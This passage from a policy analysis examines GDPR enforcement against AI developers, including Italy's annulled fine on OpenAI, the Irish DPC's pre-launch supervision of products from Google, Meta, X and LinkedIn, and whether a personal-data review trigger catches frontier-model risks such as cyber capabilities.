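- Its privacy policy was available only in English, was hard to find during registration, and did not explain that OpenAI trained its models on personal data.
- It had no means of checking users' ages, or of confirming that a parent had agreed.
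- It had not carried out the information campaign as ordered.

The last violation arose from confusion over publicity. OpenAI had placed an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and offered to make a video with the Garante. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand, and that a few newspaper pages would not reach the general public. OpenAI called it a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department at the time.

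The Garante found that OpenAI had no record of choosing a legal basis for training in time. The evidence was an impact assessment whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023, 86 days after the launch, and an undated assessment of legitimate interest that OpenAI later said it had first drafted on the same day. The Garante did not find that legitimate interest was the wrong basis for training.

A missing impact assessment could have been a violation in itself, but the Garante did not bring a charge under Article 35. Europe's best-known AI privacy case therefore never tested the duty to assess risks in advance. The Garante used the late draft of the assessment only as evidence about the legal basis. It could have framed an Article 35 charge without much difficulty, since it wrote that the technology was new and complex and could affect a very large number of people, which meets two of the nine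 criteria in WP248.

The Garante did not rule on whether legitimate interest could justify the training, or on whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR's accuracy principle. It left both matters to Ireland's DPC, because it considered them ongoing and the DPC had become the lead authority in February 2024. These are the two matters that most affect how a company builds a language model.

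The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, puts this at 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, which implies a turnover of about €950 million. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, which for OpenAI was about €38 million. The Garante also used, for the first time, its power to order a public information campaign. It required OpenAI to spend six months telling people on radio and television, in newspapers and online how ChatGPT uses their data and how to object.

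### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI's court challenge automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case, and did not rule on the other nine. The judgment therefore leaves open whether the training was lawful and whether the fine was too high.

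The GDPR does not specify what happens to a cross-border case if a company opens its first EU establishment during an investigation. The judge consulted a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that an authority with a pending case must transfer it to the authority of the country where the company is now established. An authority's competence is fixed only once it has made a final decision, after which such changes make no difference.

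The DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante filed its charges and more than eight months before the Garante adopted its decision. Based on these dates, the judge held that the Garante had been entitled to open the proceedings but should have transferred them to the DPC in February.

The Garante replied that only continuing violations had to go to Ireland. OpenAI's failure to report the leak was finished once the 72-hour deadline had passed, whereas a chatbot that makes false statements about people violates the accuracy principle for as long as it keeps making them. The Garante relied on a paragraph in which the Board wrote that the issue "mainly" concerned continuing violations.

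The judge read "mainly" as referring to frequency. A company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one, but the rule still covers finished violations. She also objected to separating finished violations from ongoing ones, because whether a violation is finished can be disputed, and an authority would have to examine the substance of a case to find out whether it was allowed to hear it. Where a company had committed several violations, two authorities could end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. Other national authorities with cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

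The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of the violations should apply. The judge answered that OpenAI's place of establishment had changed, not the rules.

National authorities keep some powers even when another country has the lead. They can handle a purely local case, take over one that the lead authority declines, or adopt provisional measures in an emergency. The judge found that none of these exceptions covered the 2024 decision. OpenAI had not asked her to review the emergency order of March 2023, issued when no lead authority existed.

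The Garante could appeal, but on 19 March 2026 it could not yet judge whether to do so because the court had not released its reasoning, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In June, after the reasoning became public, the law firm ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

### Whether the lead-authority rule worked

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) treats the judgment as a transfer of the case to another regulator. The alleged violations remain open, and the firm presumes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) will now deal with them, together with the other authorities concerned. On this view, the lead-authority rule did what legislators intended. Without it, a company could face some thirty investigations of one product, with different findings and a separate fine in each country. The rule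 also gives each company a regulator that can enforce its decisions, because the company has an office in that regulator's country.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that the transfer lets the DPC punish OpenAI for its conduct at the launch. A lead authority has its powers because a company is established in its country, and that conduct was over before OpenAI's Irish establishment existed. If they are right, the judgment removed every other authority from the case and left none that can punish the conduct. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

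The EDPB wording that the judge quoted counts against Christakis and Monga. It provides that a transferred case will continue before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority had no power to decide it. The EDPB also said that the new authority can use the evidence the first one gathered, so the DPC would not have to start again. But the opinion is guidance, as the judge acknowledged, and the EDPB can't give the DPC powers that the GDPR does not. There is therefore some doubt about whether the DPC can decide the case, though probably less than Christakis and Monga suggest.

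The results so far support the critics. In 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations of ChatGPT. By March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, none of them had published a final decision on the launch period, and the only authority that had done so had just lost in court. A decision by the DPC on that period would show that the rule can do more than cause delay. ADVANT Nctm presumed in June 2026 that such a decision was still to come.

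The timing also gives a company under investigation an incentive to open an office before the decision, because doing so can change its regulator. There is no sign that OpenAI went to Ireland to avoid this fine. It was setting up the subsidiary before the Garante first intervened, and many American technology firms had already chosen Dublin. But a less scrupulous company could do the same on purpose. The company in Case A could not, because it was established in the EU before its crawl began and so had a lead authority from the start.

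### False statements about named people

Some complaints concern accuracy, which the Garante passed to Ireland. The Polish investigation began after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. In April 2024, noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person.

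A second noyb complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. A man with no criminal record had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In the invented risk assessment for Case A, this risk still scored 9 after the company had added its safeguard.

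The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT, and the taskforce published a report in May 2024. On accuracy, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes the data to train a model, not necessarily to provide facts. But because users are likely to believe what the model writes about people, it said OpenAI must explain how ChatGPT produces its answers and how unreliable they can be. It added that such a warning does not release a company from the accuracy principle. The taskforce did not say how accurate a model has to be, and it called its conclusions preliminary because the investigations were still going on.

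Regulators outside Europe took more modest action. Japan's regulator warned OpenAI in June 2023 not to collect sensitive data without consent, and told it to explain in Japanese how it used people's data. South Korea's regulator fined the company 3.6 million won (about €2,500) in July 2023 for failing to report the March leak, which had affected 687 users there. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts announced a joint investigation in May 2023 into consent, openness, accuracy and whether OpenAI's purposes were appropriate.

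### DeepSeek and Character.AI

The Garante used its emergency power again on 30 January 2025, against the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot. It had asked them what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found their answer inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026.

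OpenAI had negotiated its return within a month. The comparison suggests that an emergency order works quickly when a company wants to stay in the market and is willing to talk, but mainly shuts out a company that denies being subject to the law.

DeepSeek could also be the next test of the Rome judgment. It has no EU establishment, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. Christakis and Monga imagine that DeepSeek opens an office in one member state and gets that office recognised a month before one of those authorities issues a fine. On the court's reasoning, that authority and all the others would have to hand over their cases.

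The Garante has continued to fine AI companies since its defeat. In July 2026 it imposed a €158,000 fine on Character Technologies, an American company whose service lets users chat with invented characters (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI*, 2026). The fine is about one ninety-fifth of OpenAI's. The company had been late in naming a representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of companies with no establishment there. It had also been late with its impact assessment, and this time the Garante listed the delay among the violations.

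### What the regulators examined

The table covers the completed actions on ChatGPT and the DeepSeek order.

| Action | What set it off | What the regulator examined | What it ordered | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, emergency order on ChatGPT, March 2023 | Press reports of the leak | Information given to people, legal basis, accuracy, access by children | A halt to processing, then nine conditions | Most of the changes OpenAI made |
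| Japan, warning, June 2023 | Concern about sensitive data | Consent and information given to people | Limits on collecting sensitive data, and a notice in Japanese | The warning |
| South Korea, fine, July 2023 | The same leak | Reporting of the leak | 3.6 million won | The fine |
| EDPB taskforce, May 2024 | Parallel national investigations | Legal basis, fairness, transparency, accuracy, people's rights | Nothing, as it had no power to give orders | Preliminary views |
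| Italy, final decision on ChatGPT, November 2024 | The investigation begun in March 2023 | Legal basis, information given to people, age checks, the leak report, the 2023 campaign | €15 million and a six-month campaign | Nothing, though Ireland may take up the violations |
| Italy, emergency order on DeepSeek, January 2025 | The companies' answers to the Garante | What data they collected, and on what basis | A halt to processing Italian users' data | The ban, as of March 2026 |

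None of these regulators assessed whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or whether it might escape its developer's control. OpenAI raised the subject in its defence in the Italian case. It told the Garante that experts had tested its models for harmful answers before release, and it cited the GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks. According to the card, outside testers had tried to find out whether GPT-4 could help with chemical weapons or hacking, and whether it could acquire resources and copy itself.

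OpenAI cited these tests to show that it protected its users, including children. The charge concerned age checks, so the Garante did not need to judge the quality of the tests and made no finding about them. The closest it came to addressing harmful capabilities was its concern that ChatGPT might give children answers unsuitable for their stage of development. Under that concern, instructions for making a poison would matter because a twelve-year-old might read them, and the remedy would be a better age check.

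## How the Irish regulator reviews AI products before launch

Ireland's DPC tries to review AI products before anyone in Europe can use them, whereas Italy's Garante first acted against ChatGPT four months after its release. The DPC can do this for much of the industry because Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok, LinkedIn, X and OpenAI all have their main EU establishment in Ireland. This makes the DPC their lead authority, and so the regulator they most need to satisfy before a European launch. The Rome judgment strengthens the DPC's position because, on that court's reasoning, a company's undecided cases pass to the DPC if the company moves to Ireland.

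Before the DPC makes a formal decision in a cross-border case, it must send a draft to the other national authorities. If one of them raises a reasoned objection that the DPC doesn't accept, the EDPB settles the dispute. But most of the DPC's AI reviews end in recommendations rather than formal decisions, so the other authorities have no draft to object to, although the DPC often discusses large projects with them.

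### From first contact to launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) monitors and advises companies outside complaints and formal inquiries, which it calls "supervision". *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a "voluntary, engagement-driven model" for influencing a product's design before the company processes any personal data. Supervision is separate from prior consultation under Article 36 of the GDPR. A company can enter supervision with an assessment that scores every risk as low, so the DPC sees projects that would never reach it under Article 36.

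Suppose the company in Case A has its headquarters in Dublin. It would tell the Data Protection Commission (DPC) about its chatbot some months before launch, or the DPC would hear of the plan and ask about it. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 352 of that year's supervision engagements directly concerned technology companies. The DPC started 200 of them and the companies started the other 152.

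The company then sends in its paperwork, which can include a briefing on the product, the impact assessment, the legitimate-interest assessment and a description of its safeguards. DPC staff read it, ask questions and hold meetings. They can also ask to see the product working, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI tool that carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. OpenAI told the DPC about the tool in February 2025. The DPC reviewed the impact assessment, then asked for a technical demonstration to see the guardrails OpenAI had described.

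The regulator then makes recommendations. Those published for ChatGPT Agent were about what OpenAI told its users. OpenAI rewrote the safety and privacy section of its help page, linked to it from the screens that introduce the tool, and added a notice there about the importance of monitoring an agent that can act on the user's behalf. It launched the tool in the EU in July 2025, five months after first contact.

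After launch, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) continues to monitor the product, and for larger projects it requires a report on how well the safeguards worked. It doesn't issue a certificate, and it writes that it "has not approved or found compliant" the AI training of either Meta or LinkedIn. At best, a company learns that the DPC doesn't plan to intervene for now.

The DPC's recommendations aren't binding, so a company can refuse them. The DPC can respond by asking the company to pause, or by opening a formal inquiry that may end in orders and fines. In an emergency, it can use section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 to ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing. The GDPR also requires companies to cooperate when an authority asks them for information, so taking part in a review is not entirely voluntary.

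A company with a poor impact assessment will probably receive a list of improvements under supervision, but in an inquiry the DPC can treat the same faults as an infringement. In 2025 it found that Ireland's Department of Social Protection had left required details out of its assessment of facial matching for a public services card. The DPC fined the department €550,000 for this and other infringements, and the department has appealed.

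In September 2024, the DPC also opened an inquiry into whether Google had met its impact assessment duties before it processed Europeans' data to develop the language model PaLM 2, as Finextra's *Google PaLM 2 AI model under scrutiny by Irish watchdog* reports. The inquiry could test Article 35, which the Italian case against OpenAI did not do. The DPC's annual report doesn't list it among the large cross-border inquiries that ended or reached a key stage in 2025.

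### About 180 products in five years

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over the creation, launch or use of about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). These included language models, age checks, facial recognition, recommender systems and agents. The number of engagements rose considerably over the period. The companies the DPC names include DeepSeek, although it is not DeepSeek's lead authority.

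Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, said in May 2026 that AI made up 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report on its approach*). Generative products made up 79% of that work, or about one in five of all engagements.

Companies' explanations to the public are the most persistent problem. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of supervision decisions involved transparency. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate. A developer of fraud detection software, for example, may worry that criminals will evade it if they learn how it works. The DPC holds that explaining afterwards does not replace the duty to inform people beforehand. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or attached to a feature people don't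 use.

The DPC's other main concern is how companies use legitimate interest to justify training. It also reports improvements in data minimisation and the protection of children. Transparency may come up so often partly because the DPC works from companies' documents. A reader can spot a vague privacy notice in minutes, but finding out whether a model has memorised phone numbers requires access to the model and time to test it.

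### Bard's missing impact assessment

In June 2023 Google was about to launch Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in the EU. The DPC said it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch. Bard became available in the EU in mid-July. Dale Sunderland, one of the DPC's commissioners, later said that Google had agreed to delay and change the chatbot after consultations with the DPC, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. The article calls the chatbot by its later name, Gemini.

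The delay lasted about a month, less than the eight weeks that a prior consultation allows. The DPC obtained the delay without having to show that Bard broke the law. Because Google had not yet provided its impact assessment, the DPC could reasonably say it could not judge the product, and Google had little to gain by launching anyway.

### Meta's eleven-month pause

After Meta paused its training plans in June 2024, the DPC used the time to obtain Opinion 28/2024 from the EDPB, according to Privacy Daily's *Early Engagement with Firms on AI Training Can Lower Privacy Risks* (2025). Meta sent the DPC revised documents in February 2025, three months before the new start date.

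The Data Protection Commission lists what Meta changed in the meantime. Meta notified users in both 2024 and 2025, gave them longer to respond, and made its objection form easier to use, ensuring that it worked inside the apps and in every European country. It also told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which would keep the posts out of training. Finally, Meta updated its methods for making people harder to identify and for filtering the training data and the model's answers.

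These improvements help people who have a Facebook account, but they do much less for someone without one who appears in a friend's public post. That person won't receive the notification and can't change the post's settings. Meta still trained on public posts by default, as it had intended in 2024.

### X and the High Court

X started using European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok on 7 May 2024. It had been in talks with the DPC about the training, but continued it through the summer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ireland's DPC Takes Twitter to Court Over AI User Data Concerns*, X introduced some safeguards only after the processing had begun. The next version of Grok was due in August.

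On Tuesday 6 August the Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the High Court (Euronews, *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint*, 2024). Two days later X agreed to stop processing the posts it had used between 7 May and 1 August. In a 2024 press release, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, the regulator said that no lead authority had taken such action before and that this was its own first use of section 134. X made its undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the court struck out the case, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced the same day.

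In its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) later wrote that its AI measures had extended to "obtaining court orders to cease processing relating to AI". That overstates what happened with X. According to A&L Goodbody's *Data protection*, the court ended the case without granting an order because the two sides had reached an agreement. A judge's reasoning would have given other companies some guidance on when training on public posts is unlawful, which X's undertaking does not provide.

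The undertaking also covered only the posts from that period of nearly three months. Suspending their use doesn't by itself remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to develop the Grok models. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis, whether training was compatible with X's original purpose for collecting the posts, and whether X informed people properly. X answered several rounds of questions, but the DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025, almost twenty months after the training began. A separate inquiry into Grok concerns sexualised images.

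### Private messages and AI agents

The DPC's most recent intervention concerns a more intimate source of data: users' email and messaging accounts. Connecting an AI agent to these accounts makes it more useful, but also lets it read what other people have written to the user. If a woman lets an agent sort her inbox, it may read her brother's emails about his divorce, and he probably won't know that the agent exists.

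The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on data that these tools extract from private messages. After talks in the preceding weeks, the companies committed not to do so. The DPC did not name them.

The regulator was much more definite about training on private communications than it had been about public posts. It called the practice a serious intrusion on users and non-users and said that it "is not compliant with the GDPR". It was less absolute about special categories of data, such as health records, which companies may not train on "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Only some companies have promised not to use such data at all, and talks on that subject are continuing.

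The commitments are about training, so the woman's agent may still read her brother's emails to sort them. The DPC says it will keep assessing other data protection problems with agents. It also reminded people that they can opt out of training, which helps only those who know that a company has their data.

### What companies changed

The table sorts the published changes by kind. It includes two smaller reviews, one of a customer service chatbot on the shopping site Etsy and one of Meta's use of facial recognition to detect scam advertisements featuring celebrities.

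| Kind of change | Where the DPC obtained it |
|---|---|
| Clearer notices | Meta's training, Meta's facial recognition, LinkedIn's training, ChatGPT Agent, Etsy's chatbot |
| Easier ways to object or opt out | Meta's training (a better form and more time), LinkedIn's training (a clearer explanation of the opt-out) |
| Data left out of training | LinkedIn (fewer kinds of data, from a shorter period), X (public posts from May to August 2024), unnamed companies (private messages) |
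| Launch or training delayed | Google's Bard (about a month), Meta's training (about eleven months) |
| Technical safeguards | Meta's training (de-identification and filters), LinkedIn's training (filters for sensitive content and better exclusion of under-18s) |

Clearer notices are the most common change and are easy for a company to make. Etsy, for example, put a link on the chatbot's greeting screen and stated in its privacy policy how long it keeps chat transcripts. These changes are probably enough for a chatbot that only answers questions about using the site.

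Leaving data out protects people more than a notice does, because it also covers those who never read the notice. LinkedIn is the best-documented example. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it wanted to start training its own generative models on members' data in early November. The DPC raised concerns without going to court or opening a formal inquiry. In response, LinkedIn narrowed the data it would use, improved its measures for excluding members under 18 and added filters to avoid sensitive material, including trade union content on certain pages and groups.

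The technical safeguards are the hardest for an outsider to judge. "Output filters" could mean a carefully tested system or a short list of blocked words, and the DPC's published summaries don't give test results. The published changes also don't restrict what a finished model can do. Excluding teenagers' LinkedIn profiles from training benefits the teenagers, but the model will write code or answer chemistry questions about as well as it would have with them.

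### Early influence and its price

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) argues that it is better to fix a product before launch than to fight over it afterwards. In its award entry, the DPC counted 97 recommendations for improvements it had made to companies before they started processing data. The count is evidence of staff activity, but a recommendation to move a link counts the same as one to exclude children's data.

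In October 2024 the DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million because it had no valid legal basis for some of its behavioural analysis and targeted advertising. LinkedIn appealed, and at the end of 2025 the High Court was still deciding preliminary questions, such as what kind of appeal the law allows. By contrast, LinkedIn accepted changes to its AI training within eight months, before it had used anyone's data.

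Formal orders can also be slow to take effect. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of user data to China and ordered it to make the transfers lawful or stop them. TikTok appealed, and in November the High Court suspended those orders until it could hear the appeal. A company that agrees to a change before launch has less reason to spend years contesting it.

One objection is that a voluntary process works best on companies that are already willing to cooperate. X talked to the DPC and trained on the posts anyway. But the company gave way within two days of the court application, which suggests that the DPC's influence depends on companies believing it will go to court. If it rarely does, companies have less reason to give up useful data on its recommendation.

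Confidentiality is a more serious problem. The DPC's annual report for 2025 describes five of roughly 180 products in some detail, and the December statement names no companies. A user who wants to know whether their email provider promised not to train on private messages can't find out from the DPC. Journalists and researchers can't check whether a company has broken a promise if they don't know which company made it. Secrecy is reasonable before launch, because companies might well show the regulator less if they expected to read about it in the press. That reason is weaker after launch, and the DPC's published accounts of LinkedIn, OpenAI and Etsy suggest that it can disclose its main recommendations without ending cooperation.

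The DPC also relies heavily on what companies tell it. During the DPC's inquiry into TikTok, the company maintained that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there. The DPC's powers are strongest in a formal inquiry like this one, so a supervision team that reviews dozens of products a year would have even less chance of catching a false statement in an impact assessment. The DPC had 295 staff for all its work at the end of 2025, and received 16,160 new cases that year.

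Critics can also argue that the DPC is too lenient. None of the four large inquiries it concluded in 2025 was about AI training, and it has let Meta and LinkedIn proceed with AI training without deciding whether that training is lawful. The fine against TikTok makes it hard to argue that the DPC fears large companies in general, but its counterparts have found its investigations too narrow before. In 2022 the EDPB directed it to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled sensitive data. The DPC went to court to challenge the Board's power to do this and lost in January 2025.

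The DPC left the legal question open, but not everyone treated it as open. The Cologne court gave great weight to a DPC press release when it allowed Meta's training, although the DPC says it never approved that training. Meta therefore gained some of the benefit of a favourable decision, even though the DPC did not have to justify one and other authorities had no draft to challenge.

The December commitments are the best evidence that the DPC's early influence can change more than notices. According to the DPC, several companies planned to train on private messages but dropped the plan before any court case or formal inquiry. A fine years later could not have protected the people in those messages as well, because the models would already have been trained on their messages.

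## Which frontier model activities the trigger catches and misses

European regulators have mostly examined the text that goes into an AI model and the product that people use. A frontier developer also trains the model on millions of programming exercises, tests whether it can break into a network, and may let its own engineers use it for months before anyone else can. A personal-data trigger covers these activities only if they involve personal data and the GDPR applies to the company. The three invented developers are all in the EU, so the GDPR clearly applies to them, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

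### Developers outside the EU

Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers processing "in the context of the activities of" an establishment in the EU, such as an office, wherever the computers are. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), one employee with a sufficiently stable role may be enough to count as an establishment. The link between the office and the processing is harder to show. A Paris sales office can provide it if the office's revenue is "inextricably linked" to the processing, even if nobody in Paris handles the data. But the Paris office doesn't bring the company's research project in California under the GDPR if that project has nothing to do with its European sales.

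Article 3(2) applies to companies with no EU establishment when they process the data of people in the EU to offer them goods or services, including free ones, or to monitor their behaviour there. The company has to aim the offer at people in the EU. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a scholarly overview, explains that having a website that Europeans can open is not enough, although using a local language or currency may be. Holding data about people in the EU is not enough either. In one of the EDPB's examples, an American company reimburses the hotel bills of employees on a business trip to France. It processes data about people in France but isn't offering them a service, so the GDPR doesn't apply.

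The EDPB applies these tests to each activity rather than to the company as a whole, so the same developer can be subject to the GDPR for its chatbot but exempt for its internal research.

The Italian order against DeepSeek applied Article 3(2) to a chatbot. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the two Chinese companies had removed their app from Italian app stores, but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in. The Garante held that the companies were "unquestionably" offering the service to people in the EU. Its order covers the data that the companies process about people in Italy as part of that service, but not unrelated research that they do in China.

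It is less clear whether the GDPR covers web pretraining. A foreign developer's crawl copies text about millions of Europeans, perhaps a year before the developer offers them a service. The EDPB counts indirect connections between processing and a service, so a regulator could argue that the training relates to the chatbot the company later sells in Europe. In the OpenAI case, however, the Garante applied the GDPR only from the day ChatGPT launched. A company that never launches in the EU would have a strong argument that the GDPR doesn't cover its training at all. Hong and colleagues point out that scraping could also fall under the GDPR if it amounts to monitoring. But monitoring typically involves tracking what somebody browses, as an advertising company does, whereas a crawler copies each page once without tracking anyone.

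Article 3(2)(a) refers to offering services "to such data subjects", which could mean that it protects only people to whom the company offers the service. On that reading, a foreign developer would have no duties to most of the people in its web corpus, or to a user's brother whose emails an AI agent reads. The Garante did not read the provision so narrowly when it required OpenAI to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to training.

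### Seven activities

The last column of this table assumes a developer with no office in the EU.

| Activity | Is personal data involved? | How certain is that? | Does the GDPR reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | Yes | Almost certain | Probably, once it offers the model in the EU; doubtful before |
| Further training on user chats | Yes | Almost certain | Yes, for chats from a service aimed at people in the EU |
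| Reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | Sometimes, through search results, real code or the starting model | Uncertain | Only if there is personal data and the work relates to an EU service |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Often little beyond records about the testers | Depends on the test | Seldom, though observing volunteers in the EU might count as monitoring |
| Internal use for AI research | Yes, in usage logs and names in code | Likely, but the amount is small | Usually not, because staff are not being offered a service |
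| Release of weights | Yes, if the model retains personal data | Disputed | Unclear, because a download page is not by itself an offer to Europeans |
| Agents with access to email | Yes, including other people's messages | Certain | Yes, if it offers the agent in the EU |

The trigger catches user chats and email agents most easily. The EDPB says in Opinion 28/2024 that the GDPR applies to personal data a company collects while a model is in use, even if the model is anonymous.

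In reinforcement learning, the trigger can apply to some parts of a project and not others. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes six open models, the largest of which learned search, office work, tool use and other skills separately. It practised in sandboxes (isolated test environments), with a search engine, or with simulated users. Searches soon return pages about real people, whereas simulated users don't represent anyone in particular.

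Tests for dangerous capabilities can involve even less personal data. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American government institutes that test AI examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, in July 2026. One test asked models to attack a simulated company network and steal its data. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for the most capable earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A simulated network can have simulated staff, so such a test can reveal a serious danger without using data about anyone except the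 people running it.

Internal use is probably the largest gap. It nearly always involves some personal data, because engineers' names appear in code and usage logs. But if an American lab has its American staff use an unreleased model to design the next one, it is hard to see how the GDPR would apply. The staff are in much the same position as the employees with the hotel bills.

Releasing a model's weights raises the dispute between the EDPB and the Hamburg authority over whether language models contain personal data. If the model does contain some, the developer is giving it to everyone who downloads the weights, and can't take it back. Each European company that uses the model has to do its own check, like the company in Case B. The duty to review therefore falls partly on many companies that know little about how the model was trained, even where it doesn't apply to the developer, which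 knows how it was trained.

### Dangerous projects and harmless ones

Cases B and C show that personal data is a poor guide to danger, whether it is present or absent. The trigger clearly applies to the hospital in Case C. A privacy review benefits the hospital's patients, but it would be a waste of time as a search for frontier risk.

In **Case B**, the trigger applies only because the project involves staff logs and a base model that may have memorised web text. The training that makes the tool dangerous would not activate the trigger on its own.

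AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, because of growing fears about AI-driven hacking. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) explains that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, then measured how well the model could exploit real software flaws. The released version completed 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material.

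The cyberattack material might name a few security researchers, but removing it doesn't change whether Moonshot's training involves personal data. The training would also meet the same criteria for an impact assessment with or without it. If Moonshot had instead kept this material and removed every person's name, privacy would have improved a good deal and the score would presumably have stayed near 90.5%.

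The earlier model had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so the cuts undid about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Most of the new model's hacking ability therefore came after pretraining, and a regulator that looked only at the web crawl would have missed the training that produced it.

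Suppose a country uses personal data to screen AI projects for review. In this invented example, it has 10,000 projects in a year, and 8,000 involve personal data. Twenty of the 10,000 could cause severe harm, and 16 of those 20 involve personal data. An official who examines all 8,000 finds 16 dangerous projects, or one in 500, and misses four. Examining 8,000 projects chosen at random would also find 16 on average. Whenever personal data is about as common in dangerous projects as in other projects, the trigger is no better than random selection at finding danger, although it may still be very good at finding privacy problems.

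### How much training data is synthetic

The trigger will miss more projects if developers can train capable models without data about people. Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. The K2 Team produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Four of its models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, so about 45% of that corpus is synthetic if it contains all 10 trillion. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on another open model, reports more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens.

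These developers publish unusually full accounts of their data. According to *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, many frontier labs have also begun building their own synthetic datasets, but none of them are public. Nobody outside the labs can say what share of the training data for the most capable models is synthetic.

Much of this synthetic text still describes real people because programs make it from text that people wrote. About 6.5 trillion of the Arcee model's tokens come from rephrasing web pages. A rephrased news story about a councillor's drink-driving conviction is still about that councillor.

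The K2 Team also filtered personal identifiers out of its web crawls. It then used a program to add questions and answers to the best web documents, including questions about which people a document mentions most often. These questions can be answered only if the names remain in the text. Developers usually design filters for personal identifiers to remove details like email addresses and phone numbers, which are only part of the personal data the GDPR covers.

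Most of the K2 Team's mathematics and programming data is not about any person. The team started with about 250 million mathematics problems, more than 80% of which were generated by a program. For programming, it had a language model write 259 million tasks, each based on a standard algorithm and a few lines of real code, which might include their author's name. This kind of material could help a model find software flaws.

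Pleias went further and trained models on synthetic data alone. It generated almost 80 billion tokens, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3. The experiment shows that fully synthetic training works for small models, but not that it would produce a frontier model. The Pleias models did considerably worse on tests that depend on broad knowledge of the web.

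Training on synthetic text doesn't avoid personal data. Pleias designed its method to make models memorise facts from Wikipedia's most important articles, which include biographies of living people. A model trained entirely on synthetic text could therefore be harder to defend as anonymous than one trained on a web crawl, if it reliably remembers facts about those people.

### Leaving the trigger's scope

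A developer that wants to avoid a review could try to remove the personal data, a step the EDPB's scraping draft encourages. Successful removal protects privacy, as the law intends. But anyone using the trigger to find dangerous models will then miss the project, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

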